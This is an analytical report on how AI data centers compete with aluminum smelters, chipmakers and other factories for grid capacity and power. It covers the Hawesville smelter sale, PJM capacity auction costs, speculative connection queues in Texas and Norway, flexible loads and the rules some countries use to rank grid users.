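An AI data center's computers cost far more than its electricity. The IEA estimates that a cutting-edge AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. That is roughly $1,000 per MWh if the owner has to recover the investment within five years of constant use, and about $500 if it has ten. Raising the power price by $10 per MWh adds one or two percent to that cost. Paying $115 per MWh instead of $40 for 480 MW costs an extra $315 million a year, which no smelter could absorb at world prices. An AI company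 could reasonably accept it to avoid leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips without power.

### The sale of Hawesville

Century's smelter at Hawesville, on the Ohio River, started up in 1969. It was the second-largest smelter left in the country, able to make 252,000 tonnes a year, and an important source of the high-purity metal that aircraft and weapons makers use. Century stopped production in 2022, when energy prices jumped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and cut more than 600 jobs. The company expected to reopen the smelter within a year but never did.

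In 2024 the Biden administration awarded Century up to $500 million toward a new smelter, and the company's chief executive, Jesse Gary, said he was considering northern Kentucky. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) describes the governor's disappointment when Century announced in January 2026 that it would instead build in Oklahoma with Emirates Global Aluminium. On February 2 Century announced the sale of Hawesville to TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner.

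TeraWulf bought the site for its grid connection. TeraWulf (2026) described "immediate access" to several high-voltage lines, a live substation and about 480 MW, with more than 250 acres to build on. It agreed to pay $200 million in cash and a 6.8% stake, according to Construction & Demolition Recycling. The cash is less than three months' rent under the later lease, although TeraWulf has to build the campus first. The first phase should open in the second half of 2027, about a year and a half after the purchase, while a new connection of that size takes five to ten years in many places.

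In October 2026, Alcoa also agreed to sell part of the land at its closed smelter in Massena, New York, to an unnamed data center company for up to $315 million. Alcoa shut the smelter in 2014 after foreign producers undercut it, and a bitcoin miner moved into part of the building in 2018. The site's existing equipment can supply up to 435 MW of power.

### Did the data center displace the smelter?

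Century Aluminum shut its Hawesville smelter in 2022, before the AI building boom, and blamed the cost of energy. American smelting had already been shrinking for decades. The country had about 30 primary smelters in 1980, 25 in 2000 and four in operation by the start of 2026, and output fell from 3.7 million tonnes in 2000 to about 670,000. Cheap Canadian hydropower and rising American power prices explain most of the decline.

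The sale ended any chance of a restart, as Gallucci (2026) noted in *Loss of green smelter highlights Kentucky's need for clean electricity*. How much that matters depends on how likely a restart was. Alcoa estimates that reviving an idle 54,000-tonne line at its Warrick plant in Indiana would cost about $100 million and take a couple of years. At the same cost per tonne, restarting all of Hawesville would have cost more than $450 million, and Century would still have had to find a cheap power contract. Century had not reopened the plant in more than three years, the last eight months under a 50% tariff. Selling was an ordinary business decision, and Century kept a stake in the new project.

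Two other smelters, however, have restarted idle capacity or plan to. Century restarted 50,000 tonnes of capacity at Mount Holly, South Carolina, after signing a new long-term power agreement with the utility Santee Cooper. In July 2026 Magnitude 7 Metals said it would restart about 75,000 tonnes at New Madrid, Missouri, by the end of the year. Gallucci reported in *US aluminum is poised for a comeback* that the world market had also tightened by August, after war damaged large smelters in the Middle East. A partial restart at Hawesville might have looked better then than it did in February. The United States gave up that option on 252,000 tonnes of capacity, which had some value because the country imported 60% of its aluminum in 2025.

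Data centers may also have helped keep power prices high after 2022, though their effect is hard to separate from that of gas prices.

### The harder case is a new smelter

Beerman did not think Alcoa's existing smelters were competing directly with data centers. She expected new smelters to struggle, because they have to find a power contract in a market where other buyers will pay far more than a smelter can pay and stay profitable. Arms makers that want to expand face much the same problem.

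The Oklahoma project will test whether a new smelter can secure enough power. Its owners plan to make 750,000 tonnes of primary aluminum a year at Inola, near Tulsa, which would more than double American output. At 14 to 15 MWh per tonne, the smelter would draw 1.2 to 1.3 GW around the clock, more than a one-gigawatt AI campus. The developers can't start construction without a power contract, and by August 2026 they had been negotiating with the local utility for more than a year without finalizing one. Gary hoped to break ground by the end of 2026 and produce metal by the end of 2029.

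The project faces obstacles besides power. Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, has sued over its foreign ownership and pollution risks, and in August he asked a court to block construction while the case proceeds. Leaders of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation oppose smelters on their reservation. Data centers may also not be to blame for the long power negotiation, since any utility would think hard before promising 1.2 GW at a low price for decades.

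The planned smelter would replace some of what Hawesville made. Its output could include about 20,000 tonnes a year of high-purity metal suitable for defense, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awardee to Build First American Aluminum Smelter Since 1980*. Until it opens, buyers will have to find that metal elsewhere.

### When rules for data centers catch a smelter

Some states have responded to data centers with large-load tariffs, which are utility schedules of rates and terms, not import duties. They typically require very large customers to sign long contracts, make minimum payments and post collateral, so that households don't pay for a substation that nobody uses.

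Missouri adopted its policy in 2025, which may cover the New Madrid smelter. Restarting 75,000 tonnes of annual capacity there would take about 125 MW, as much as a sizeable data center, and the smelter would face the same cost structure as one. Annie Sartor of Industrious Labs, which campaigns for cleaner heavy industry, warned that a framework meant for data centers could make it harder for manufacturers to operate. Each $1 increase in the price of a MWh adds $14 to $15 to the cost of a tonne of aluminum, while a data center's owner would hardly notice the increase.

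Her objection has merit, but the rules guard against the risk that a large customer will leave and the others will have to pay for the equipment that served it. The New Madrid smelter, once Missouri's largest single consumer of energy, cut or stopped production in both 2016 and 2024. A state that wants to spare smelters therefore has to either subsidize them, openly or through other customers' bills, or write terms that depend on what a customer makes, which means ranking users by purpose.

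### How a forecast raises every customer's bill

PJM's capacity market affects manufacturers that never bid against a data center. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, normally three years ahead, and adds a reserve. Power plants then offer capacity at auction, and every plant with an accepted offer receives the same price per megawatt per day.

Because every plant receives the same price, the total bill is very sensitive to demand. Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW, and the most expensive plant it has to accept is offered at $100 per MW-day. The plants together receive $10 million a day. If the forecast then adds 5,000 MW for data centers, and the next plants are offered at $200, the region pays $200 for all 105,000 MW, or $21 million a day. A 5% rise in forecast demand has more than doubled the bill, though the data centers may not exist yet.

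Something like this seems to have happened in PJM. Its capacity auction price rose from $28.92 per MW-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and has stayed above $300 since, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, measured data centers' effect on the 2027/28 auction by rerunning it without them in the forecast. The actual auction cost $16.4 billion. Removing existing and expected data centers cut that by about $6.5 billion, or 40%. About $6.2 billion of the reduction came from removing data centers that had not yet been built but might open in time, Utility Dive reported.

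The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) overstates this result in a headline claiming that forecasts of unbuilt data centers cost customers $47 billion over three years. That was the total cost of three auctions, of which the monitor attributed $21.3 billion to forecast data centers. The association's other figures, a 61% increase from speculative forecasts and a 4% increase from existing and committed data centers, are sound. They express the same finding relative to the lower bill.

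### The bill of a 400 MW plant

A plant in PJM's region that draws 400 MW day and night and buys its capacity at the auction price would pay 400 MW times 365 days times that price each year. The table shows that bill alongside the monitor's estimates. The 2026/27 totals are calculated from the monitor's published sums.

| Delivery year (from June) | Price per MW-day | Bill for 400 MW | Total auction cost | Attributed to data centers |
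|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $4.2 million | not estimated here | not estimated here |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $39.4 million | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $48.1 million | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $48.7 million | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $47.5 million | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The plant's yearly bill rises by about $44.5 million between 2024/25 and 2027/28, or $12.70 per MWh over 3.5 million MWh. For a smelter, the capacity charge alone would add about $184 per tonne, slightly more than the effect of the ten-dollar rise worked out above.

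If the monitor's 40% applied evenly to every customer, data centers would be responsible for about $19 million of the plant's 2027/28 capacity bill, or $5.50 per MWh. Customers on average pay more. The monitor calculated that data centers added $10.48 per MWh, or 9%, to PJM's wholesale price from January through July 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). A factory that runs constantly spreads its capacity charge over more hours than a household or an office does.

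Many manufacturers also don't pay the full auction price. PJM (2026) points out that customers who own power plants or have fixed-price contracts are not exposed to it. But a fixed-price contract protects a company only until it expires, and suppliers will take the auction price into account when they price a new one.

Hawesville is a poor example of this mechanism because it lies outside PJM, as TeraWulf's account of its purchases shows, and it closed two years before PJM prices jumped.

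### How far the counterfactual goes

The monitor's calculation assumes a nearly fixed supply of power plants. But some owners would have built or closed plants differently if they had expected less demand, and faster construction would have softened the effect of the data centers. Sofi concludes that the estimate should be read narrowly and does not mean that data centers alone caused the price. The monitor accepts that the balance of supply and demand would eventually have tightened without them, but more slowly, leaving the market more time to respond.

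A price cap and floor also make the $6.5 billion smaller than the difference would have been in an unrestricted market. PJM introduced them after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor. The cap held the 2027/28 price at $333.44, and without the limits the same auction would have cost about $26.3 billion. The floor kept the modeled price without data centers from falling as far as it might have.

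The cap also limits what manufacturers pay for capacity. Without it, the 2027/28 price would have been $529.80, according to Calpine Energy Solutions' *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025), and the 2028/29 price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. At those prices, the 400 MW plant would pay $77 million in the first year and $81 million in the second. The cap covers one more auction, for 2029/30, which PJM scheduled for December 2026.

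Others blame PJM itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the AI and power industries, rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. Its report, *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), argues that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and that PJM's market design was the main cause of higher bills. This is compatible with the monitor's finding, because an auction that buys too much capacity or underestimates what plants can supply would produce high prices sooner once demand grew. PJM expected data centers to account for 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW of growth in the 2027/28 forecast.

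PJM attributed missing its reserve target in that auction to the surge in data centers and supply-chain trouble. It fell short again the next year, by 6,831 MW. Manufacturers are therefore paying more for a grid with smaller reserves.

Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Its president, Joseph Bowring, argues that this is the only way for technology companies to keep their promise to shield other customers from the cost, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). The outcome also matters to arms production because many of the country's aluminum and titanium plants are in PJM's region.

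### Steel, chemicals and chips

Aluminum is among the industries most exposed to the price of power. Steelmakers that melt scrap in electric arc furnaces are less exposed. They use about half a megawatt-hour per tonne, so a rise of $10 per MWh adds about $5 to the cost of a tonne that sells for hundreds of dollars. They can afford to bid for power, and a full substation or a long wait for a connection is a bigger threat to them.

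Chip factories can pay even more for power. A rise of $10 per megawatt-hour would cost a 100 MW factory about $8.8 million a year, which is minor for a plant that costs billions to build. A data center is unlikely to outbid a chipmaker, but it can reserve the capacity that a new factory needs. SAFE's *Powering Prosperity* (2025) lists chipmaking, steelmaking and aluminum smelting among five industries whose power supply the country should plan for alongside AI. Its main proposals are more high-voltage lines and a national plan that gives factories the same priority as AI.

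In Taiwan and South Korea, chipmakers are among the largest users of electricity, and their expansion strains the grid even without new data centers nearby. A data center there competes for power with companies the government badly wants to keep. The Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, has a crowded grid that delays many kinds of business. A strained grid in any of these countries does not by itself show that a chip company lost power to a data center.

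A chemical project in Norway looks at first like a clear case of displacement. Iverson eFuels had planned since 2021 to make ammonia at Sauda from hydrogen produced with electricity. *Norway Ammonia Plant Plans Dropped as Company Eyes Data Center Development* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the company dropped the plant in March 2026 and said it would consider a data center on the site.

However, the ammonia project lost its power reservation before Iverson thought of a data center. Its planned opening had slipped from 2027 to 2031, and just before Christmas 2025 Statnett, Norway's grid operator, withdrew the 270 MW reservation because the project was more than two years late. Statnett said that new capacity would be available only after a grid upgrade expected between 2033 and 2035, so Iverson gave up on ammonia. A data center of the same size would presumably face the same wait.

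The project was also financially fragile. Producing 200,000 tonnes a year with 240 MW of hydrogen equipment takes around 10 MWh per tonne. That is not far below what aluminum requires, but the product normally sells for much less. A small rise in the price of power can make such a plant unviable, even if no other buyer is competing for the electricity.

### Data centers as customers

Data centers also buy what these factories make, including aluminum and steel for buildings, cooling and power equipment. Spending on AI chips pays for new chip factories. Jason Kaplan, an analyst at S&P Global, called electrification and data centers the "booming sectors" for aluminum in January 2026, when high prices were already weakening demand from ordinary construction.

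This is a strong reply for chipmakers, since much of the new capacity would have no purpose without AI. It is weaker for American smelters, because a data center can use Canadian aluminum as easily as American. Higher demand also raises the price of the metal without giving a smelter the cheap power contract it lacks. Other buyers of aluminum, such as builders, then have to compete with data centers for the metal.

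TeraWulf instead claims that its load at Hawesville will support the local grid's reliability and help pay for the grid. The claim about payment is plausible, because lines and substations cost about the same whether anyone uses them or not. Since 2022 the region's other customers have had to cover more of that cost without the smelter, and a new user that pays its share would reduce their burden. The reliability claim is more doubtful, because a 480 MW load also needs power plants that can supply it at the evening peak, and those plants may no longer have spare capacity.

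Local people have to weigh the data center against whatever else they can still get. It will bring construction work and a fraction of the smelter's permanent jobs. John Holbrook, who leads a council of building unions in the area where Century had considered building its new smelter, was disappointed to lose a project he had called life-changing, but he now wants his members to build data centers.

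## How much of the shortage is real, and can new supply or flexible use end it?

PJM's customers have paid billions of dollars for generating capacity to serve data centers that do not exist yet. The share of that capacity they need depends on how many of those data centers developers finish. The main evidence for that number is the applications developers file with grid companies, and many applicants will never build anything.

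### Why developers apply for more than they build

Applying for a grid connection costs little. Under the old Texas rules, a developer could join the queue by filling in an information form, according to Cobler's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). In Norway, joining is free. But a late place in line can delay a project worth billions, so developers have reason to apply before their plans are firm. Each early application lengthens the queue and gives other developers a reason to apply even earlier.

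Demand forecasts may also count one project several times. A developer that wants a single 300 MW campus can ask three utilities for 300 MW each and build wherever it gets an answer first. The utilities then expect a total of 900 MW of new demand, although each has counted its own applicants correctly. Sofi notes that FERC, the federal regulator, has warned about this double counting.

Other projects fail for lack of money. Many applicants are land developers who hope to find a tenant, as TeraWulf found Anthropic at Hawesville, and a bank is unlikely to finance an expensive building that nobody has agreed to rent. Martucci reported in September 2026 that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned data center capacity to come online. The share of grid requests that lead to working data centers is probably lower, since a developer can file a request long before it has a plan.

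### Requests and peak demand

The table compares what developers have asked for with the highest demand in each region.

| Region | Peak demand | Requested or planned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | 91 GW | 474 GW, about 90% for data centers | 5.2 |
| Norway | just over 25 GW | 31 GW for data centers | 1.2 |
| PJM | 161 GW | 48.5 GW of data centers | 0.3 |

The rows measure slightly different things. PJM has no queue for large loads and relies on utilities to report what they expect, so its figure comes from a count of planned projects. Norway's figure includes 4.2 GW of reservations, 9.1 GW in the queue and 18 GW of inquiries, according to Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). The inquiries are the least firm of the three, and without them Norway's ratio falls to about one half.

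Requests to connect to the Texas grid keep growing. ERCOT's count rose from 438 GW in Billo's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026), prepared for its early June board meeting, to 474 GW in Vegas's *ERCOT Update* (2026), which the chief executive presented to state senators in late July. That 36 GW increase exceeds Norway's peak demand.

By April 2026, developers had asked ERCOT for 445.8 GW, but only 5.9 GW was drawing power and another 3.2 GW was approved but not yet operating, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Nobody had submitted any studies for 321 GW, or 72% of the total. Norway has 0.8 GW of data centers connected.

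A small part of such a queue can still overwhelm a grid. If a tenth of the requested Texas sites were built, they would need 47 GW, more than half of the state's record demand. Some of the requests are clearly real. ERCOT (2026) reports that in August 2026, 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with a planned peak of 6.6 GW over five years, had finished every step except ERCOT's final approval to switch on.

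### How operators screen requests

Grid operators have started to ask for evidence that large load requests are real. Since July 2026, PJM has required utilities to state whether a customer has signed a contract and to ask whether the customer has applied elsewhere, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). PJM looks for firm commitments for the next few years and treats later projects as uncertain.

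ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero, examines many large loads together because studies done one at a time went out of date whenever another applicant arrived nearby. To enter, most developers must control a site, disclose similar requests and put up security of $50,000 per megawatt. Those that want ERCOT to treat their load as a near certainty must also show, depending on their route, that they have ordered slow-to-deliver equipment, signed a building contractor or found a customer for the computing.

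The first gate removed more than half of the requests. By late July, 315 projects totaling 274 GW were ineligible because they lacked a qualifying study, and 47 more, totaling 20 GW, because their developers had not sent the computer model that ERCOT needs to simulate the load. About 205 GW remained eligible.

The deposit is probably too small to screen out many speculative projects. For a 300 MW campus it is $15 million, while the finished campus with its computers would cost $12 billion to $15 billion. A well-funded developer can pay about 0.1% of that price at each of several sites to keep its options open. The deposit is a heavier burden for a factory, which costs much less per megawatt. The contracts and equipment orders are harder to fake and cost more to cancel.

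In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of data centers in the queue. Nexithon Technologies' blog post *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) describes interim results, which suggest that many applications lack supporting evidence. ERCOT reviewed answers from 257 developers and sent further questions on 80% of them. Developers often lacked proof that they controlled a site or had ordered equipment, and some had unclear links to other applicants. A project with missing paperwork may still be real. KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that on December 4 ERCOT was still asking developers for permission to publish their answers. It plans to file its findings on December 10.

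Batch Zero screening covers only loads of 75 MW or more, so a developer can avoid it by staying below that size. In April, ERCOT counted 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 MW, totaling 8.8 GW. Nexithon Technologies reports a concern in ERCOT's filing that such loads could use up capacity set aside for others and leave little room for ordinary growth. That growth includes manufacturers such as machine shops and parts factories.

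### How far the forecasts have moved

In April 2026, ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand at 367.8 GW in 2032, four times the record peak. ERCOT immediately said the forecast was wrong because it had to include requests that arrived too early to judge. It now wants to finish verifying the first batch of requests before it publishes a replacement.

PJM had planned a special "backstop" purchase of 6,800 MW of generating capacity to cover its shortfall. After utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the purchase might be as small as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). The purchase could shrink by more than 90% even though forecast demand fell by a much smaller percentage, because a shortfall is a small difference between two large numbers. In a region with a peak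 of 161 GW, lowering the forecast by 4% is enough to erase a gap of 6,400 MW.

Earlier warnings may overstate the shortage for the same reason. PJM's consultant, Charles River Associates, said in August that the region would fall about 30 GW short of its reserve requirement in the early 2030s, according to S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026). The firm compared supply with PJM's 2026 load forecast, which predates the utilities' cuts. The gap is probably smaller now, but it could shrink a lot from 30 GW and still be serious.

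Data centers are also only part of the problem. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission points out that old power plants have been closing while new ones come online slowly, so the region's spare capacity would have shrunk even with modest growth in demand. PJM expects enough power for the winter of 2026–27, with 182 GW available against a forecast peak of about 147.5 GW. That peak would be a winter record, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026).

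### "A lot of air" in Norway

Reynir Jóhannesson, director of Norway's data center industry association, argues that the queue for grid power overstates real demand, saying there is "a lot of air" in it. Valle's *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen* (2026) also describes an estimate that capacity already reserved could cover most of the industry's growth.

The figures support him on the size of the queue. Reserved capacity is five times what Norwegian data centers have connected, and using it would take several years of fast building. Most of the 27 GW in the queue and in inquiries will probably never become demand.

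But the argument is little help to a factory that needs power soon. Even if the queue is mostly speculative, its reservations keep others out, as Nammo found in 2023. If the industry is right, data centers would also lose little if Norway stopped making new reservations for them, though the industry's association is unlikely to want that.

### Making room under the peak

Flexible connections are the fastest way to fit more users on the existing grid, because operators size grids and power plants for a few extreme hours. If a region's demand peaks at 100 GW and exceeds 95 GW in only 40 hours a year, a new 5 GW load would fit in the other 8,720 hours without new power plants. In the 40 peak hours, it would have to cut its use by up to 5 GW. If the cuts averaged 2.5 GW, it would lose 100 GWh a year, or 0.23% of the 43,800 GWh it could otherwise use.

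Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University applied this reasoning to the United States in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 of the largest grid areas, which cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They then added a constant new load to each area's demand and calculated how large that load could be while keeping total demand below the highest seasonal peak the area had already served.

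| Share of its yearly energy the new load gives up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The figure in the first row is about a tenth of the country's peak demand. In nearly 90% of the affected hours, the new load could keep at least half its power.

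The 76 GW figure was meant as a first estimate, and several of its assumptions are generous. It leaves out limits on power lines, so that much new load would not necessarily fit where developers want to build. It also assumes that the plants that met past peaks would be available whenever demand approached that level again, although owners use the mild months for repairs. Some of those plants have since closed, and new loads that don't have to cut back have used part of the spare capacity. In a hydropower country such as Norway, a few dozen hours of cuts would not help in a dry year, when the shortage lasts months.

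An AI company should still usually accept such power cuts if doing so lets it start even a few months earlier. Its buildings and computers cost roughly $1,000 per megawatt-hour when spread over five years, so a gigawatt campus that gives up 0.5% of a year's operation loses about $44 million. Waiting a year for a firm connection would cost 200 times as much.

### What trials have shown

The published tests of whether AI data centers can cut their power use when the grid is strained are small. In May 2025 the software company Emerald AI ran one on 256 Nvidia chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. On a day of high electricity demand, its software slowed or paused the jobs that could wait and protected the urgent ones. Colangelo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that power use fell by 25% for three hours while the jobs still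 met their agreed standards.

The cluster drew roughly a quarter of a megawatt, about a thousandth of what a large campus draws. Training a large model ties tens of thousands of chips to one job, and slowing that job is different from postponing a few jobs among many. Services that answer users' questions have the least room to reduce their power use, often at the hours when the grid has the least spare capacity.

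A 25% cut may also be too small for a full grid. The hypothetical substation with 10 MW to spare could accept a 40 MW user only if that user could shed 30 MW, or 75%. In the tightest hours of the Duke calculation, the new load has to drop by more than half. Software can therefore provide part of the cut, but batteries or backup generators have to cover the rest. Most data centers already own generators, which usually burn diesel under air permits that limit their running hours.

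Companies have begun to sign contracts on this basis. In August 2025 Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce machine-learning work when their grids are short of power. By September 2026 more developers were accepting flexibility, Martucci reported. Landlords are less able to offer it, because tenants who pay for constant power have little reason to give any up.

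### The Texas law of 2025

Texas has made some flexible use compulsory through Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, which applies to loads of at least 75 MW. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that allows their power to be cut when ERCOT orders rolling blackouts. In an emergency, before households lose power, ERCOT can also order large loads with backup generators to run those generators or use less power. The law exempts some critical industrial customers and gas facilities from the equipment rule.

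If several gigawatts of data centers had been running during the 2021 winter storm, when Texas chip factories were shut down, such a law would have let ERCOT cut power to the data centers first. A factory that connects to the Texas grid now gains some protection from data centers' demand for power, unless the factory is also a large load without critical status.

The law does much less for a factory that is still waiting. The authority to cut a data center's power in an emergency frees no capacity for others if engineers still plan the grid as though the data center will always draw its full load. However, ERCOT's Batch Zero rules let developers register as "controllable" loads, which the operator can turn down in ordinary shortages. The first study's results, due in April 2027, should show how much capacity this frees. PJM is also planning new curtailment rules for data centers, according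 to Patel's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026).

### Bringing your own power plant

A developer can avoid the queue for the grid by building generators on its own land, but it still has to wait for the equipment. Charles River Associates found that recent gas turbine projects took about 36 months from order to operation, while the IEA gives a wait of around five years. Both can be right, because the recently finished projects placed their orders before the rush of 2025. A developer who ordered a large turbine in December 2026 could expect power between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. The plant also needs transformers and switchgear from the same manufacturers that supply grid companies.

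Cost is a smaller obstacle than turbine supply. A new gas plant costs roughly $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt, about 5% of what a cutting-edge AI data center costs. AI companies can therefore outbid utilities for turbines, but paying more doesn't quickly produce more turbines. Margarita Patria, who leads forecasting at Charles River Associates, calls the limit "not simply a price equation".

Private plants may also need more spare capacity than a shared grid. A 300 MW campus with no grid connection could run on six 50 MW turbines, but it would want perhaps two spares in case one failed while another was under repair, which is a margin of a third. PJM's margin for the coming winter is lower, at about 24%, because many customers share the spare plants. If the campus instead keeps a grid connection as backup, the grid company has to hold 300 MW for it or reserve the right to refuse it power.

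An efficient gas plant powering a one-gigawatt campus burns about 160 million cubic feet of gas a day. Fifty such plants would burn 8 billion cubic feet a day, around 7% of American production. Ammonia plants and some steelworks need gas as a raw material, and power plants elsewhere need it to supply other factories. On-site generation takes a data center's demand off the grid, but the data center still competes with these users for gas, and in winter it may depend on the same pipelines that CSIS considers a weak point for arms production.

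Smaller turbines arrive faster but pollute the surrounding neighborhood. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used them to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, when it could not get enough power from the grid. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines there, none with an air permit. The county had exempted generators that stay for less than a year from air permits. Residents of nearby, mostly Black neighborhoods, who already lived with heavy industrial pollution, protested for months. The county then permitted 15 of the turbines in July 2025.

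Some developers instead want to connect directly to an existing power plant. This can be even faster, but it adds no electricity, so other customers lose whatever the data center takes. Senate Bill 6 lets Texas regulators attach conditions to these connections so that ERCOT can still call on the plant in an emergency. The rule covers plants that existed before September 2025. It doesn't apply to a new plant built with a data center, because the rest of the grid never relied on it.

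### New plants and lines

New supply for all users is the only remedy that increases the power they share, but its queue is as inflated as the queue for demand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 GW of power plants and batteries waiting to connect in the United States at the end of 2025, according to Nexithon Technologies. By the end of 2025, owners had completed only 13% of the capacity they applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 and had withdrawn about three quarters. Projects that started up in 2025 had typically waited more than five years.

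Public money has not solved the shortage. Texas set up a fund of up to $9 billion in low-cost loans and grants, mainly for new gas plants. By early November 2025, developers had withdrawn at least eight projects, about 35% of the capacity first proposed, mostly because of permit and equipment delays, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. In 2026, Pin Oak became the first plant from the fund to win approval for commercial operation. Its 459 MW is less than half of what a one-gigawatt data center campus would need.

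Texas builds power plants faster than most places, adding about 23 GW of generation in 2024 and 2025. For the last quarter of 2026, ERCOT expected about 4.0 GW of new plants, roughly matching the 3.9 GW of new large loads it expected. But solar and batteries made up 72% of the capacity waiting to connect in mid-2026, and solar parks do not help at the winter evening peak.

New transmission lines take the longest to build. In April 2025 Texas regulators approved the state's first 765-kilovolt lines, which have more than twice the voltage of its existing main network, to carry power to the oil fields of the Permian Basin. Utilities had approval for 1,329 miles of these lines by the end of that year, according to ERCOT's *2025 Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025). Batch Zero will divide capacity among its applicants for each year from 2028 to 2032, and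 those years are a reasonable guide to when most of the new network could start to help. PJM has proposed studying large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). That would shorten the paperwork, which is only the first part of the wait.

### Which conflicts each remedy removes

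The dates in the table are rough, and assume that somebody starts at the end of 2026.

| Remedy | Earliest large effect | Conflict it eases | Conflict it leaves or moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter screening | 2027 | Unreal projects blocking real ones | Real projects competing with each other |
| Flexible connections | 2027–2028 | Shortage at the peak hour | Dry years; users that cannot stop |
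| Emergency cuts | In force in Texas | Who loses power in a crisis | Who gets a connection |
| On-site gas plants | 2029–2031 | A full substation or line | Gas, turbines and clean air |
| New shared plants | 2029–2032 | Generating capacity and, later, prices | A full substation or line |
| New main lines | Early 2030s | Transmission between regions | Local connections |

Screening would not have helped Nammo in 2023, because the data center across the lake was a real project with a tenant. Flexible power use might have helped. TikTok's first contract was for 90 MW, and a 25% cut like the one achieved in Phoenix would have freed about 22 MW in the tightest hours. That is nearly as much as all the power Nammo has received or expects to need by 2030. This comparison makes flexibility look more useful than it would have been, because storing and serving videos is harder to postpone than AI training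 and part of the shortage was inside the industrial park. Still, if the grid company could have offered the data center a partly flexible contract, it would have had some power to give the ammunition factory.

These measures would help the aluminum industry less. The Hawesville smelter already had a grid connection but lacked cheap power. A flexible data center would help a little by keeping its demand out of the capacity auction, and enough new power plants would eventually lower prices. Until then, a data center that builds its own gas plant may even raise the price of the gas used to generate a smelter's electricity.

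## Which governments rank users for grid connection, and how?

New power plants and lines take years to build, so some governments have begun to change who gets existing capacity first. The alternatives to first come, first served fall into four types, and a country can use several at once.

| Type | Who decides | Test | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Grid company, under general rules | Land, planning consent, money, progress | Early applicants with slow projects |
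| Social or economic use | Politicians or a regulator set categories, and grid companies apply them | What the power is for | Users in the lower categories |
| National security | Government, one customer at a time | Whether the country's security requires it | Holders of reservations that the favored user needs |
| Pause or quota | Government or grid operator | Whether the applicant is a data center | New data centers |

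### Proving that a project is real

A readiness rule keeps the queue but makes applicants show that they can build. Norwegian grid companies must assess project maturity for every request for 1 MW or more, according to *Endringer i energiloven mv*, the government's March 2026 bill on grid priority. A mature project gets a reservation if the grid has room. Otherwise it joins a queue ordered by the date each applicant proved its maturity. A developer that stops making progress can lose its reservation or its place in the queue.

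Since July 1, 2026, Statnett has applied stricter tests to loads of 100 MW or more, including projects that already hold reservations, according to its *Modenhetskrav for forbrukstilknytninger ≥ 100 MW* (2026). Many commenters on the plan argued that projects developed under the old criteria should not lose their positions because of new ones. Statnett reported that they saw clear transition rules as decisive for investment and trust.

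One customer has appealed a December 2025 decision by the energy regulator over a canceled reservation. In the appeal, which NVE forwarded to the national energy appeals board, the customer argues that Statnett added terms to their agreement on its own and then used them to cancel the reservation. It also argues that the regulator barely considered what the customer had already invested.

Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, designed a similar system with three gates, which it expected to introduce on June 3, 2026, according to doi.dk's *Energinet tightens requirements to get new electricity projects online faster* (2026). At the first gate, an applicant must show that the municipality's plan allows the project, or that the municipality wants it, and pay a deposit of DKK 500,000. At the second, it must submit complete technical documents and evidence that it can obtain an approved local plan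 within 12 months, and at the third, it must submit the approved plan.

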